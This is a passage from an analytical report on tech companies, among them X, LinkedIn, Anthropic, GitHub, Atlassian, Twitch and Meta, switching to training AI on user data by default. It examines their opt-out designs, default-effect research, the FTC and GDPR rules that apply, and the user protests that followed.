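Liu's own figures also qualify the finding that people withdrew. Creators may have posted less than before, but the privacy-sensitive accounts as a group posted about 5% more in the final month than in the first. But Liu excluded deleted accounts, so the study may be missing the people who left X most decisively. It also ends in mid-December, so it cannot show who left later.

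Anxious posts about privacy had more engagement, and Liu also concludes from this that X's recommendation system rewarded anxious posts and hid calm ones. Readers could have produced that pattern by replying to the posts that moved them, whatever X's software recommended. Liu acknowledges that the study could not observe the recommendation process, but presents the conclusion as an established fact in the discussion.

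The thesis is more useful as a close reading of how a group made up mostly of artists understood the change. They described it as theft and betrayal, and complained that they could find no clear way to opt out. Its findings are also a reason to be cautious about reports that users are leaving a service over its terms. Even in this unusually worried group, most of those who announced they were leaving were soon posting again.

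### X after the protest

X did not withdraw the clause or make training opt-in. In June 2026 it still trained Grok on American users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). The setting's name and wording had changed. Roboin Blog (2026) found that it referred to "public data" instead of "posts", and the newer term might also cover things like profile details. Some users found the switch greyed out, and one tester got it to work by adding a date of birth to the account, which meant giving X more personal information in order to refuse training.

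X has also asked the FTC to lift a long-term privacy order at the end of 2026, arguing in part that this is critical to American leadership in AI. The FTC imposed the order in 2022, when it fined Twitter $150 million for targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts. The agency took public comments on X's request until 2 July before voting on it.

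X has backed down mainly when a regulator intervened. In November 2026, after a request from the Irish regulator, it suspended training on information that Grok Bot, its AI agent, gathered about other people. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a report by POLITICO, does not specify how much of this information X had already used.

An agent that can open a person's inbox gives a company access to material much more private than public posts. It can also read messages from people who have never used the agent and do not know it exists. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train on private messages reached through agents and similar tools. The companies have promised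 not to, and the regulator said such training would break EU data-protection law.

### LinkedIn

LinkedIn users found a similar setting in September 2024, before the company updated its privacy policy to explain it. A later lawsuit alleged that LinkedIn had added the setting in August and changed the policy on 18 September, according to The Express Tribune's *LinkedIn sued for sharing user data to train AI models* (2025). Opting out did not affect training that had already happened.

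LinkedIn excluded members in the European Economic Area and Switzerland from the default, and it suspended training on British members' data after the UK's data-protection regulator raised concerns. Members in the United States and many other countries had to find the setting themselves to opt out.

In January 2025, Alessandro De La Torre sued LinkedIn in California on behalf of its Premium subscribers, accusing the company of giving customers' private messages to third parties to train generative models. ITPro's *LinkedIn lawsuit over AI model training withdrawn* reports that the suit sought $1,000 for each Premium user. If true, the accusation would have been much more serious than the original complaint about training being on by default, because someone discussing a job offer in a private message does not expect a third party to train on it.

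De La Torre dropped the case nine days after filing it. LinkedIn lawyer Sarah Wight denied that the company had used private messages for training, writing, "We never did that," according to Marketing-Interactive. De La Torre's lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, said LinkedIn had shown his firm evidence that it had not, though he blamed the company's "belated disclosures" for the confusion, according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn AI Training Data Lawsuit Dismissed*.

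This is better evidence than most companies have offered for such a denial. LinkedIn persuaded a lawyer who had good reason to doubt it, whereas Dropbox's users had only the word of Dropbox and OpenAI. But the public has not seen the evidence and cannot judge how much of LinkedIn's training data it covered. Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn Lawsuit Over Use of Customer Data for AI Models Is Dismissed* (2025) also notes that De La Torre withdrew the case "without prejudice", which left him free to sue again.

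After the suit, LinkedIn kept training on profiles and public posts, which it had never denied doing. In November 2025 the company extended the training to members in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, excluding private messages. LinkedIn again turned the setting on by default, but this time it announced the change several weeks in advance.

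## Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian: earlier policies reversed

Three companies were as open about their plans as LinkedIn was in November 2025, but made a bigger change. Each dropped an earlier policy of not training on customers' data, or of training only with permission. Anthropic announced its change in August 2025, the code-hosting site GitHub in March 2026, and the office-software maker Atlassian in April 2026. Users did not have to interpret a licence or find a setting by chance to learn of the plans, and the companies' intention to train was clear. People objected to the reversal and to the trouble of refusing.

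### Anthropic's choice for Claude users

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they had opted in. Wheeler (2025), writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the move to an opt-out rule in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, describes the same change as "giving users the choice" to let the company use their data.

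Each description is partly right because of the design of the pop-up window shown to existing users. TechCrunch reported that the window had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, below it, a much smaller switch for training, which was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning off the switch had agreed to training. New users set their preference while signing up.

Existing users could put off the decision until 8 October 2025, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic had first set the deadline at 28 September, according to the change log in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

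At X, people who did nothing were included in training, whereas someone who ignored Anthropic's window stayed out of training and eventually lost access until they answered. But many people click through a window that blocks their work, and for them the result was the same as under an opt-out rule. Anthropic could have left the switch unset and required users to choose, which would have taken almost no extra effort because they all had to click something anyway.

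Anthropic also keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training, and otherwise for its existing 30-day period. One switch controls both, so a user cannot allow training and keep the shorter period. The five-year period also applies to feedback, such as a thumbs-up on an answer. According to EMARKETER, some people on Reddit said they were reconsidering Claude because of the five-year period.

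The new rule covers only new or resumed chats and coding sessions, and it excludes any conversation the user deletes before training. It applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through those accounts. The default setting is the same on all three plans. Anthropic exempted customers under its commercial terms, which cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and access through the API.

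Anthropic still had the policy in September 2026, according to James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

### GitHub's three positions

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It is separate from Microsoft's chatbot of the same name. GitHub (2023) said that individual subscribers could opt in to having their code used as training data. It later said in its help pages that it did not train on prompts, suggestions or code snippets by default, and that the setting "cannot be enabled". According to a post by Classmethod, a Japanese technology company, GitHub's terms on 3 March 2026 still ruled out training on data from any plan.

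On 25 March GitHub reversed this. From 24 April it would train on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. It exempted the Business and Enterprise plans, and students and teachers who get Pro free, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*. Users who had already turned off an older setting that let GitHub use their data for "product improvements" did not have to opt out again.

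GitHub mainly argued that models learn more from real work. It had built its first models from public data and hand-written samples. Over the previous year it had added interaction data from Microsoft employees and seen "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates (the share of suggestions that programmers keep) in several programming languages. GitHub expected data from a wider range of people to improve the models on more kinds of tasks.

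This is reasonable evidence that such data helps, although GitHub published no figures, and a programmer may accept a suggestion that later turns out to be faulty. It is weaker evidence for the opt-out default. GitHub did not report how much improvement it could have gotten from volunteers' data, and it had not yet begun to use data from its own staff.

GitHub also described the change as established industry practice, citing Microsoft, the programming-tool maker JetBrains, and Anthropic, which had reversed its own policy seven months earlier.

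### Private repositories "at rest"

A private repository is a project that only its owner and invited people can see. GitHub promised not to train on the content of private repositories "at rest", a security term for data in storage rather than data being sent or processed. GitHub said it chose the phrase deliberately.

If a developer keeps 200 files in a private repository and works on three of them with Copilot switched on, Copilot sends the model the code around the cursor and other relevant passages to make suggestions. GitHub may collect those passages for training, along with the developer's comments, the suggestions they accept, file names and the repository's structure. GitHub does not fetch the text of the other 197 files from storage.

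The promise matters because without it GitHub could train on everything its customers store. But the more a developer uses Copilot, the less of a project the promise protects. An AI agent that reads dozens of files to find a bug would presumably expose far more code than autocomplete does. GitHub at least explained the exception directly after making the promise, unlike Zoom or WeTransfer, whose users had to work out the scope of a licence for themselves.

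In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub also extended its licence over users' content to its affiliates, including Microsoft, which may use the data to develop AI. Outside AI companies may not use it for their own training. GitHub told The New Stack, in an article copied by letscooking, that it may keep interaction data for up to five years, though often for less. It says it filters out passwords, access keys and personal information before training. Vazquez-Elsayed (2026), who works for a company that sells a code-review tool, points out in *Copilot's April 24 Data Policy* that GitHub has published nothing on how accurate the filters are.

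### What the votes on GitHub's announcement measure

Press coverage of the protest relied heavily on votes under GitHub's discussion post. The Register counted 59 thumbs-down and three positive reactions on 26 March, according to Intelligibberish's *GitHub Copilot Will Train on Your Code Starting April 24*. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* gives 172 thumbs-down by the same date, and an undated TechSpot report gives 117. Four days before the deadline, Vazquez-Elsayed found 275 thumbs-down, 12 upvotes and 146 participants in the discussion.

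Microsoft had said in July 2025 that 20 million people had used Copilot, so the 275 votes amount to about one user in 73,000. The 20 million includes people who had stopped using Copilot and business customers whom the change did not affect, but even with a tenth of that total, the voters would be only about one in 7,300.

Almost everyone who reacted to the post disliked it. The votes are weak evidence of what other Copilot users thought, because people who seek out a policy discussion tend to have a complaint. Most users probably never saw the post, so their silence doesn't mean they approved.

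The most popular comment, with 114 upvotes, argued that a company that really wanted consent would ask people to opt in. Others complained about GitHub's opt-out process. Its email did not link directly to the setting, which was at the bottom of a long page. The label beside the "Disabled" option read "You won't have access to the feature", which sounded like losing Copilot altogether, although people who opt out keep all of Copilot's functions.

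Freelancers had a more serious problem because the switch covers a whole account. A programmer with both personal projects and confidential client work cannot allow training on one and refuse it for the other. Many client contracts forbid sharing code with third parties, and collecting snippets for training might breach them even if no model reproduced the code. GitHub says it excludes repositories that belong to paying organisations, even when someone works on them with a personal subscription, but that would not help a freelancer who keeps a client's code in a personal repository.

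Some institutions did not rely on GitHub's exclusions. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned training off and have written approval.

Several subscribers objected to paying for Copilot Pro while also supplying training data. One asked for a discount, and another pointed out that OpenAI had given free usage to developers who agreed to share data. GitHub kept the policy, and by autumn 2026 the policy also applied to a newer individual plan called Max, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

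### Atlassian's defaults by plan

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks and software bugs, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. About 300,000 organisations use its cloud products, according to *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* (Carey, 2026). In April 2026 Atlassian announced that it would use customers' data to improve its products and AI features for everyone.

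The site Claw Times reports that as late as November 2025 Atlassian's support pages said customer data was "never used to train, fine-tune, or improve AI models or services". According to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, however, the company had already used such data, but only to improve the experience of the organisation it came from. The two accounts are consistent if the older statement referred only to models that serve many customers. On either account, Atlassian had not previously used one customer's data to improve its products for another.

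Atlassian divides the data into two kinds. "In-app data" is customer content, such as the text of Confluence pages and the titles, descriptions and comments in Jira. "Metadata" is broader than the word usually suggests, and itself has two parts:

- Content attributes are measurements, such as the complexity of a Confluence page or the number of points a team has assigned to a task to show how much work it involves.
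- Common patterns are phrases, keywords and topics taken from searches, custom settings and conversations with Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. The examples given are "vacation policy" and "recap team activity".

Common patterns are pieces of text that employees typed. Atlassian says it keeps only those that appear often across many customers, which should exclude a secret project's name.

The defaults depend on the most expensive plan in an organisation's account. The table lists them alongside the opt-out rules in Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*.

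| Highest plan | Metadata by default | Can the customer refuse? | Content by default | Can the customer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Yes |
| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes |

Only an organisation's administrators can change these settings, so employees depend on their employer's choice, as they did at Slack. Any administrator can switch off the sharing of content. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reports that only the highest-paying customers can opt out, which is true only of metadata.

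If an organisation moves from Enterprise to a cheaper plan, Atlassian gives it 30 days to review the new settings and then turns metadata sharing back on.

Atlassian does not use any data from some customers, including government bodies and organisations that must comply with HIPAA, the US law on health records. Schools and universities are not exempt, even those run by governments. Atlassian also does not use data from products without a sharing setting, such as Trello and Loom.

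Atlassian justifies compulsory metadata sharing by saying it de-identifies and aggregates the data first. It applies the same safeguards to Enterprise customers' data, yet lets those customers refuse. This is probably due more to their bargaining power, or to the option to refuse being a selling point, than to any difference in risk.

### Retention and the promise to retrain

Atlassian says it will retrain any models trained on a customer's data if that customer opts out or deletes an app. Anthropic and GitHub did not promise to retrain models. After an opt-out, Anthropic only keeps the data out of future training, and GitHub only stops collecting it.

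Retraining is much easier for some models than others. Atlassian's FAQs specifically describe training only for search models, which use common keywords to rank results better. A company can regularly rebuild a small ranking model without data from customers who have opted out, but doing the same for a large language model would be very expensive. Unlike Slack, Atlassian did not limit its new policy to predictive models, so its promise to retrain could become expensive to keep.

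Atlassian says it will remove content from its training datasets within 30 days and metadata within 90, but it does not say when it will finish retraining its models. Carey reports that Atlassian will retrain the models within 90 days, which seems to combine the metadata deadline with the promise to retrain.

Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* allows the company to keep data that it can no longer link to a particular customer, including common patterns, for up to seven years. Opting out does not remove this data because, as with Slack, a company can remove a customer's data only while it can still link the data to that customer.

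Atlassian drew a smaller response from customers than GitHub did, but the response raised the question of price directly. On 12 May a Premium customer asked on Atlassian's forum whether they could refuse metadata sharing without moving to Enterprise (Farrier (2026), in *Premium customers*). Honicon, an Atlassian business partner, publicly argued in *We need to talk about data protection, Atlassian!* that data protection must not be a premium feature. It suggested that customers who could not accept the metadata rule should consider whether Atlassian's cloud products were still right for them.

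Atlassian went ahead with the change on 17 August as planned, according to a later version of its FAQs. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* says the company had given administrators access to the settings between 16 April and 19 May.

### What it costs to refuse

Anthropic and GitHub users can refuse AI training on their data for free, but they have to notice the change, find the switch and understand its label. GitHub users also have to make one choice for all their projects.

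An Atlassian customer's administrator can refuse to share content in a minute or two, but refusing to share metadata requires buying the Enterprise plan or leaving. Moving years of tasks and documents to another service is slow and expensive, so a small firm on a Standard plan has little practical choice about metadata.

| Company | Who can refuse | Cost of refusing | Data used before refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
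| Anthropic | The user | None | Remains in models already trained |
| GitHub | The user | None, but covers the whole account | GitHub stops collecting new data |
| Atlassian, content | An administrator | None | Removed within 30 days; models retrained |
| Atlassian, metadata | An administrator on Enterprise | The Enterprise plan | Partly removed within 90 days; some kept for up to seven years |

Atlassian's policy also weakens the usual division between consumers and businesses. King and colleagues had described a two-tiered system in which business customers were protected by default. Nearly all of Atlassian's customers are organisations, and customers on most plans must now share some data. The smallest organisations, which are least likely to have a lawyer reading the terms, share the most.

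A company could defend this as an ordinary trade, since Free customers get valuable software partly in exchange for their data. The argument is weaker for Standard and Premium customers, who already pay and signed up under a different rule.

### Whether a company may loosen a privacy promise

In February 2024 FTC staff published a warning titled *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. They wrote that companies holding large amounts of user data have a strong incentive to rewrite their privacy promises so they can use the data for AI. A company might break the law if it adopted looser practices and told consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms, they warned.

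The warning was aimed at hidden policy changes that apply to data people have already handed over. It did not forbid companies from changing their policies. Staff guidance is not a binding rule, so the warning's force comes from the law against unfair or deceptive practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

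- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Timing matters because of the second condition. People who read a clear notice today can stop using the service or watch what they type from then on, but they cannot undo having shared a confidential document three years ago, when they were relying on the company's promise not to train on it.

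The FTC has brought cases over retroactive changes to privacy policies since 2004, when it accused Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. In 2023 the agency accused the genetic-testing company 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, of expanding the list of companies it could share data with and applying the change to existing customers without notifying them or getting their consent.

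Both companies settled for small sums, $4,608 for Gateway and $75,000 for 1Health.io, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The FTC's general position, set out in a 2012 privacy report, is that a company needs people's express consent before it uses their data in a materially different way from what it promised when it collected the data.

By that standard, Anthropic's change looks fairly safe. The company announced it, made everyone respond and excluded old conversations from training unless the user resumed them. The weakest point is that the training switch was on by default. The FTC might not accept that clicking "Accept" above it was express consent to training on an old chat the user later reopened.

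GitHub gave 30 days' notice and limited the change to interaction data from 24 April onward. Some of the code programmers send through Copilot after that date will be years old, but they will have had notice before sending it.

Atlassian's change is harder to defend as purely forward-looking, even though the company gave four months' notice. Its FAQs do not limit the use of content to pages written after 17 August, so a document from 2022 could be included unless an administrator has switched content sharing off. Customers below Enterprise cannot turn off metadata sharing and could avoid it only by leaving before the change took effect. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but a larger organisation would more likely have to rely on its contract.

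Contract law also requires notice. In *Douglas v. Talk America*, a US federal appeals court held in 2007 that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking whether a contract has changed. Customers who keep using a service after receiving an email or in-app notice, like those GitHub and Atlassian sent, will usually struggle to argue that they never agreed to the new terms, though the notice does not settle whether those terms are fair.

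European law puts more limits on changing such policies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data for one purpose may use it for another only if the two purposes are compatible, the person consents, or a specific law allows it. Compatibility depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they gave the company their data, so an earlier promise never to train on it would count against the company.

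The company also needs a legal ground for the training. GitHub's updated privacy statement names AI development as a "legitimate interest" for users in the European Economic Area and the UK, and Wheeler found that Anthropic relies on the same ground. A company using it must weigh its interest against people's rights and let them object. The opt-out is therefore part of what makes the training lawful in Europe, and a company cannot offer it only to customers on its most expensive plan.

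Atlassian would presumably answer that the right does not apply because de-identified, aggregated metadata is no longer personal data. That is true only if nobody can reasonably trace the data back to a person, and removing names and email addresses is not always enough to prevent this. Even then, the GDPR covers the earlier step, in which Atlassian's software reads an employee's searches and conversations with Rovo to find common phrases.

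## Twitch: why a company chose opt-out

In August 2026, an executive at Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, gave a blunt reason for training on user data by default, saying that people would not agree if the company asked them first. Companies usually defend the practice by citing better products or what their competitors do, as GitHub did.

On 12 August Twitch announced on its support account that streamers could now stop Amazon from training generative models on their channels. The switch, "Training for Generative AI", was in the Security and Privacy settings and already on. Twitch had sent no email and shown no pop-up, according to the legal complaint described in PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (2026). 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* noted that rumours had circulated for about a week. A screenshot of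 the switch spread after Zach Bussey, a streamer who reports on the platform, found it.

The setting covers a channel's live streams, recordings, clips and chat, and the text and pictures on its page. Twitch's help page, quoted in LiveReacting's *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), gives the example of using a streamer's voice to refine speech-to-text models, which would improve captions on Twitch and across Amazon. Switching the setting off keeps the channel out of future training of Amazon models that generate text, audio, images or video. Twitch still runs other AI on the channel, for example to moderate chat and recommend streams.

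Within hours, nearly 14,000 people had upvoted a demand on Twitch's support forum to make the setting opt-in, according to Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams* (2026).

### Minton's explanation

That day Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, and Mary Kish, its head of community, took questions for about an hour on *Patch Notes*, the company's livestream. Asked about the default, Minton replied, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in. That's honestly the answer." He acknowledged that the decision was "very upsetting to the community". He also said that almost every service trains by default and that Twitch was unusual in letting people refuse. According to The Next Web's *Twitch will train Amazon’s AI on your streams* (2026), he said he would leave the setting on if he were a streamer.

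When asked why Twitch had not emailed people, Kish said that not everyone reads their emails. That is a reason to use a pop-up as well as an email, but Twitch used neither. Anthropic had shown a year earlier that a company can ask every existing user whether it may train on their data.

### Whether Amazon had already trained on streams

Minton said on the livestream that he did not know what Amazon had already used. Yet in 2024, when an interviewer at an event held by The Information asked whether Amazon trained AI models on Twitch, he answered "Yeah, for sure". He described that work as prototyping, not production. By his account, some training happened about two years before streamers could refuse it. Neither company has said how much more training followed. Most of the material was public, as it was on X.

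Twitch also revised its privacy notice and terms of service on 12 August. It added to the notice that it uses data "to develop or deploy our generative AI models and services". In the terms, it replaced a sentence about using its licence to make money from Twitch with one about the business of "Twitch and/or its affiliates", which include Amazon.

Warren Pandiscia, a Connecticut streamer with more than 900 followers, sued both companies on 20 August. He argues that Twitch would not have needed the new wording if the old licence had already allowed the training. LiveReacting, which sells streaming software, disputes press reports that Twitch rewrote its terms to take people's streams, correctly noting that the terms never mention AI. But training a model for Amazon to sell fits the new sentence much better than the old one. Twitch could still argue that the old sentence only gave an example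 of what the licence allowed and did not limit it.

Pandiscia's other arguments rest on promises that Twitch had left in its documents. Twitch said it would not make its privacy policy less protective of data it had already collected unless people consented. Under its terms, its licence to a streamer's content ends when the streamer deletes it, subject to exceptions that do not include AI training. But as The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training* (2026) points out, Pandiscia does not allege that any Twitch stream went into Nova Reel, the one Amazon model he names, or that any model reproduced his work.

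Twitch kept the opt-out default. When LiveReacting rechecked the help page on 7 September, the passages it had quoted in August had not changed. Some Twitch users have reported that the setting turned back on by itself, as ChatGPT users also reported that September, and nobody has established why.

### People who refused but appear in someone else's stream

A stream often includes people other than its owner, such as guests, teammates talking over a game, viewers typing in the chat and, in outdoor streams, passers-by. Twitch applies its training setting to each channel rather than each person. If a viewer who has opted out comments on a channel that hasn't, Amazon may train on the comment. But a streamer who opts out protects everyone who chats on that channel.

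During the livestream, someone asked about people who had opted out but appeared in another person's stream. Minton called it "a good question" but did not answer it, according to Hawkins (2026) in *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI*. Minton said Twitch had no plans to show who had opted in or out, so guests and viewers cannot check a channel's setting before they speak or type. People in a Zoom meeting whose host had agreed to training were in a similar position, but Zoom showed them a notice.

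Chat is the easier part to fix because each message carries the name of the account that posted it. Twitch could remove the messages of everyone who has opted out before it passes a chat log to Amazon, but it has chosen to apply the channel owner's setting instead.

Voices and faces are much harder to separate. To remove a person from a video, Twitch would first have to recognise them, and running face or voice recognition on every stream would be a worse intrusion than the training. Twitch could instead exclude any stream in which someone had opted out, at least where guests join through a Twitch account, but Amazon would lose a lot of data. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of people have opted out and that 20 people take part in a stream. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 20 have left training on is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so Twitch would have to exclude about 64% of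 such streams. This also wouldn't help a passer-by with no Twitch account, who has no setting to change.

Pandiscia's lawyers argue that Twitch's design makes it impossible to get the consent of everyone in a stream, because Twitch never asks the other people. They use this argument to support a claim under California's law on intercepting communications, which they make as part of an unfair-competition claim. No court has ruled on it.

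### The default effect

Minton was relying on the default effect, which psychologists and economists have measured many times. People tend to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing. Changing a setting takes effort, and many people never learn that it exists. Some take the default as a recommendation, and others see it as something they already have and would lose by switching.

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had filled in an online health survey for permission to contact them about more surveys. One group had to tick a box marked "Notify me about more health surveys" to agree. Another had to tick a box marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" to refuse. In the first group 48.2% agreed to further contact, and in the second 96.3% did.

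The two boxes differed in both wording and default, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. Each had an effect, and the effects added up. The stakes were low, since the worst outcome was an unwanted email, and people who answer surveys are presumably more willing than most to receive another. But everyone in the experiment saw the question, while most Twitch streamers did not, so the default probably mattered more on Twitch.

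Later studies have found the effect in many settings. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change in design, but it varied widely between studies.

The evidence on data sharing in particular comes from several kinds of choice:

- In a field study on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors, Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the design of cookie notices. They estimated in *(Un)informed Consent* that if sites left every box unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to cookies from outside companies.
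- Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found that taking the refusal button off the first screen of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. They had only 40 participants.
- Australia ran its national electronic health record as an opt-in scheme from 2012, and about a quarter of the population had joined by 2018. The government then made it opt-out, with months of publicity, and about 10% refused.
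- Since April 2021 Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The analytics firm Flurry put the share who agreed at roughly a quarter worldwide within the first year.

None of these choices was about training AI. YouTube is a closer comparison because creators can let outside companies train on their videos through a setting that is off by default, according to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*. The share of creators who have turned it on would directly test Minton's claim.

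### A worked example

If a hypothetical service has a million users and 5% of them ever change a setting, 950,000 people take part under an opt-out rule, compared with 50,000 under an opt-in rule. The company gets 19 times as many participants with opt-out, although 95% of its users do nothing in either case.

Suppose that 300,000 people would agree and 700,000 would refuse if the company asked everyone directly, and that everyone who changes the setting does so to match their own wishes.

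| Rule | Takes part | Takes part but would have refused | Left out but would have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 950,000 | 650,000 | 0 |
| Opt-in | 50,000 | 0 | 250,000 |

Neither rule enrols exactly the 300,000 users who would have chosen to take part. Opt-out puts more people in the wrong group here because most would refuse. If 700,000 would have agreed instead, opt-in would leave out 650,000 willing people, and opt-out would enrol 250,000 unwilling ones.

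Wrongly enrolling users is also harder to correct than wrongly leaving them out. Users who were left out can join next month and lose little. Opting out stops future training, but Twitch offers no way to withdraw content from a model that Amazon has already trained.

### What a low opt-in rate means

If only a few per cent of streamers had opted in, Twitch would not have known why the rest stayed out. They might have read about the training and rejected it, never noticed the setting, or noticed it but seen no benefit to themselves, since Twitch's main example was better captions, while Amazon would gain models it could sell.

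One way to tell refusal from inattention is to make people choose, with no option selected in advance. Johnson and Goldstein did this in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asking 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% of those who had to opt out. Among people who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, so the low opt-in rate did not reflect widespread refusal.

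Apple's prompt also makes people choose, but there the result was the opposite, with about three-quarters saying no. The wording may have put some of them off, because Apple requires apps to ask for permission to "track" people, and an app could describe the same practice much more favorably. Even so, the result suggests that low opt-in rates for commercial uses of data reflect a good deal of refusal, and not only people overlooking the question.

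Twitch's case is probably closer to Apple's than to organ donation. Minton called the policy upsetting to the community and evidently expected people to refuse, not merely forget. The votes on the support forum also suggest this, but like the votes on GitHub's announcement, they come from people who sought out the discussion, and nobody has surveyed a random sample of streamers.

Offering streamers payment would test whether they refused because the benefit was too small. The complaint cites the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays Reddit to train on its posts. If Twitch offered streamers a share of a similar fee and many agreed, the small benefit would have been part of the reason they refused earlier.

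### The case for opt-out

Twitch can reasonably argue that volunteers would make poor training data. Captions need to work for every accent, and the few streamers who opt in might be unusually keen on technology or speak mostly one language. Tesary Lin and Avner Strulov-Shlain found some support for this in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), an experiment that asked people how much money they would want for sharing their Facebook data. People asked for 14% to 22% less when the default was opt-out rather than opt-in. A default that brings in most people can make the data more representative, but Lin and Strulov-Shlain also found that collecting more data can make it less representative when the default sways some groups more than others.

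Minton also argued that other AI developers were probably already training on Twitch's public streams, with or without permission, and that streamers who left would not necessarily find better terms. Google trains on YouTube videos without letting creators refuse. Twitch's policy is better because it includes an off switch, which Kish described as a response to streamers who did not want to train generative models, according to TechSpot (2026). But that does not explain why training had to be on by default.

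The argument from inattention is the best general defence of opt-out. When most people would agree if asked, an opt-out rule saves them from having to opt in, and the few who object can opt out. This defence works only if the company has good reason to think that most people would agree, and informs everyone clearly enough for objectors to act. Australia's health record came fairly close to meeting both conditions. Twitch met neither, since its product chief expected nearly everyone to decline and the company did not email users.

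Twitch might also have needed fewer people than Minton implied. The complaint estimates that 3.2 million to 6.9 million creators go live each month. If 1% opted in, Amazon would have 32,000 to 69,000 channels to train on. That might be too few for a video generator, which needs a vast range of scenes, but it could be plenty for improving captions, the use Twitch put forward.

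## Meta: plans paused by regulators, courts and protest

Twitch kept its opt-out rule after the protest, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads, has twice had to postpone plans to use other people's material for AI. In June 2024 it paused training on Europeans' public posts, though it eventually went ahead after giving people more notice and an easier way to refuse. In autumn 2026 it paused new terms covering the websites of businesses that use its platforms.

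### The plan for Europeans' public posts

In September 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Reuters that the company had trained its chatbot on public Facebook and Instagram posts, excluding anything people had shared only with friends and family. In May 2024 Meta began notifying Europeans that from 26 June it would do the same with their public posts, photos and captions. Anyone who objected had to fill in a form and explain why.

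The privacy group noyb, which took up the Grok setting on X two months later, complained to data-protection authorities in 11 countries on 6 June and asked them to use an urgent procedure. It objected that Meta was not asking for consent and argued that Meta's privacy policy was worded so broadly that the company could train on almost any personal data it held. Meta described a much narrower plan, covering public posts by adults and what people typed to its AI features. As with Zoom a year earlier, critics focused on what the policy allowed rather than on what the company said it planned to do.

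Meta paused the plan on 14 June after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company for the EU, asked it to on behalf of the other European authorities. Andrews notes in *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar* that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office had also raised concerns. Meta called the delay "a step backwards for European innovation".

Users were protesting at the same time. Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated images, grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in roughly a week as artists looked for an alternative to Instagram. That September, hundreds of thousands of people shared a "Goodbye Meta AI" message that claimed to withdraw their permission but had no legal effect. Meta had paused its plans in Europe, where regulators could stop it, but it kept training on Americans' public posts. The protest was just as visible in the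 United States, but users there had no general right to refuse.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on users' data, under threat of a daily fine. It lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform people better and make refusal easier. In Britain, Meta resumed its plan in September with a simpler objection form. The Information Commissioner's Office said it had not approved the plan but would monitor how Meta carried it out.

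### Consent or legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, even if the data is public. Two of them are relevant here.

Consent has to be a free, specific and informed choice that a person expresses through an action. A setting that the company has already turned on does not count. If Meta needed consent, it would have had to ask users to opt in.

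Legitimate interest lets a company go ahead without asking, provided it passes a test with three steps:

1. The company has a lawful, real and clearly stated interest, such as developing a chatbot.
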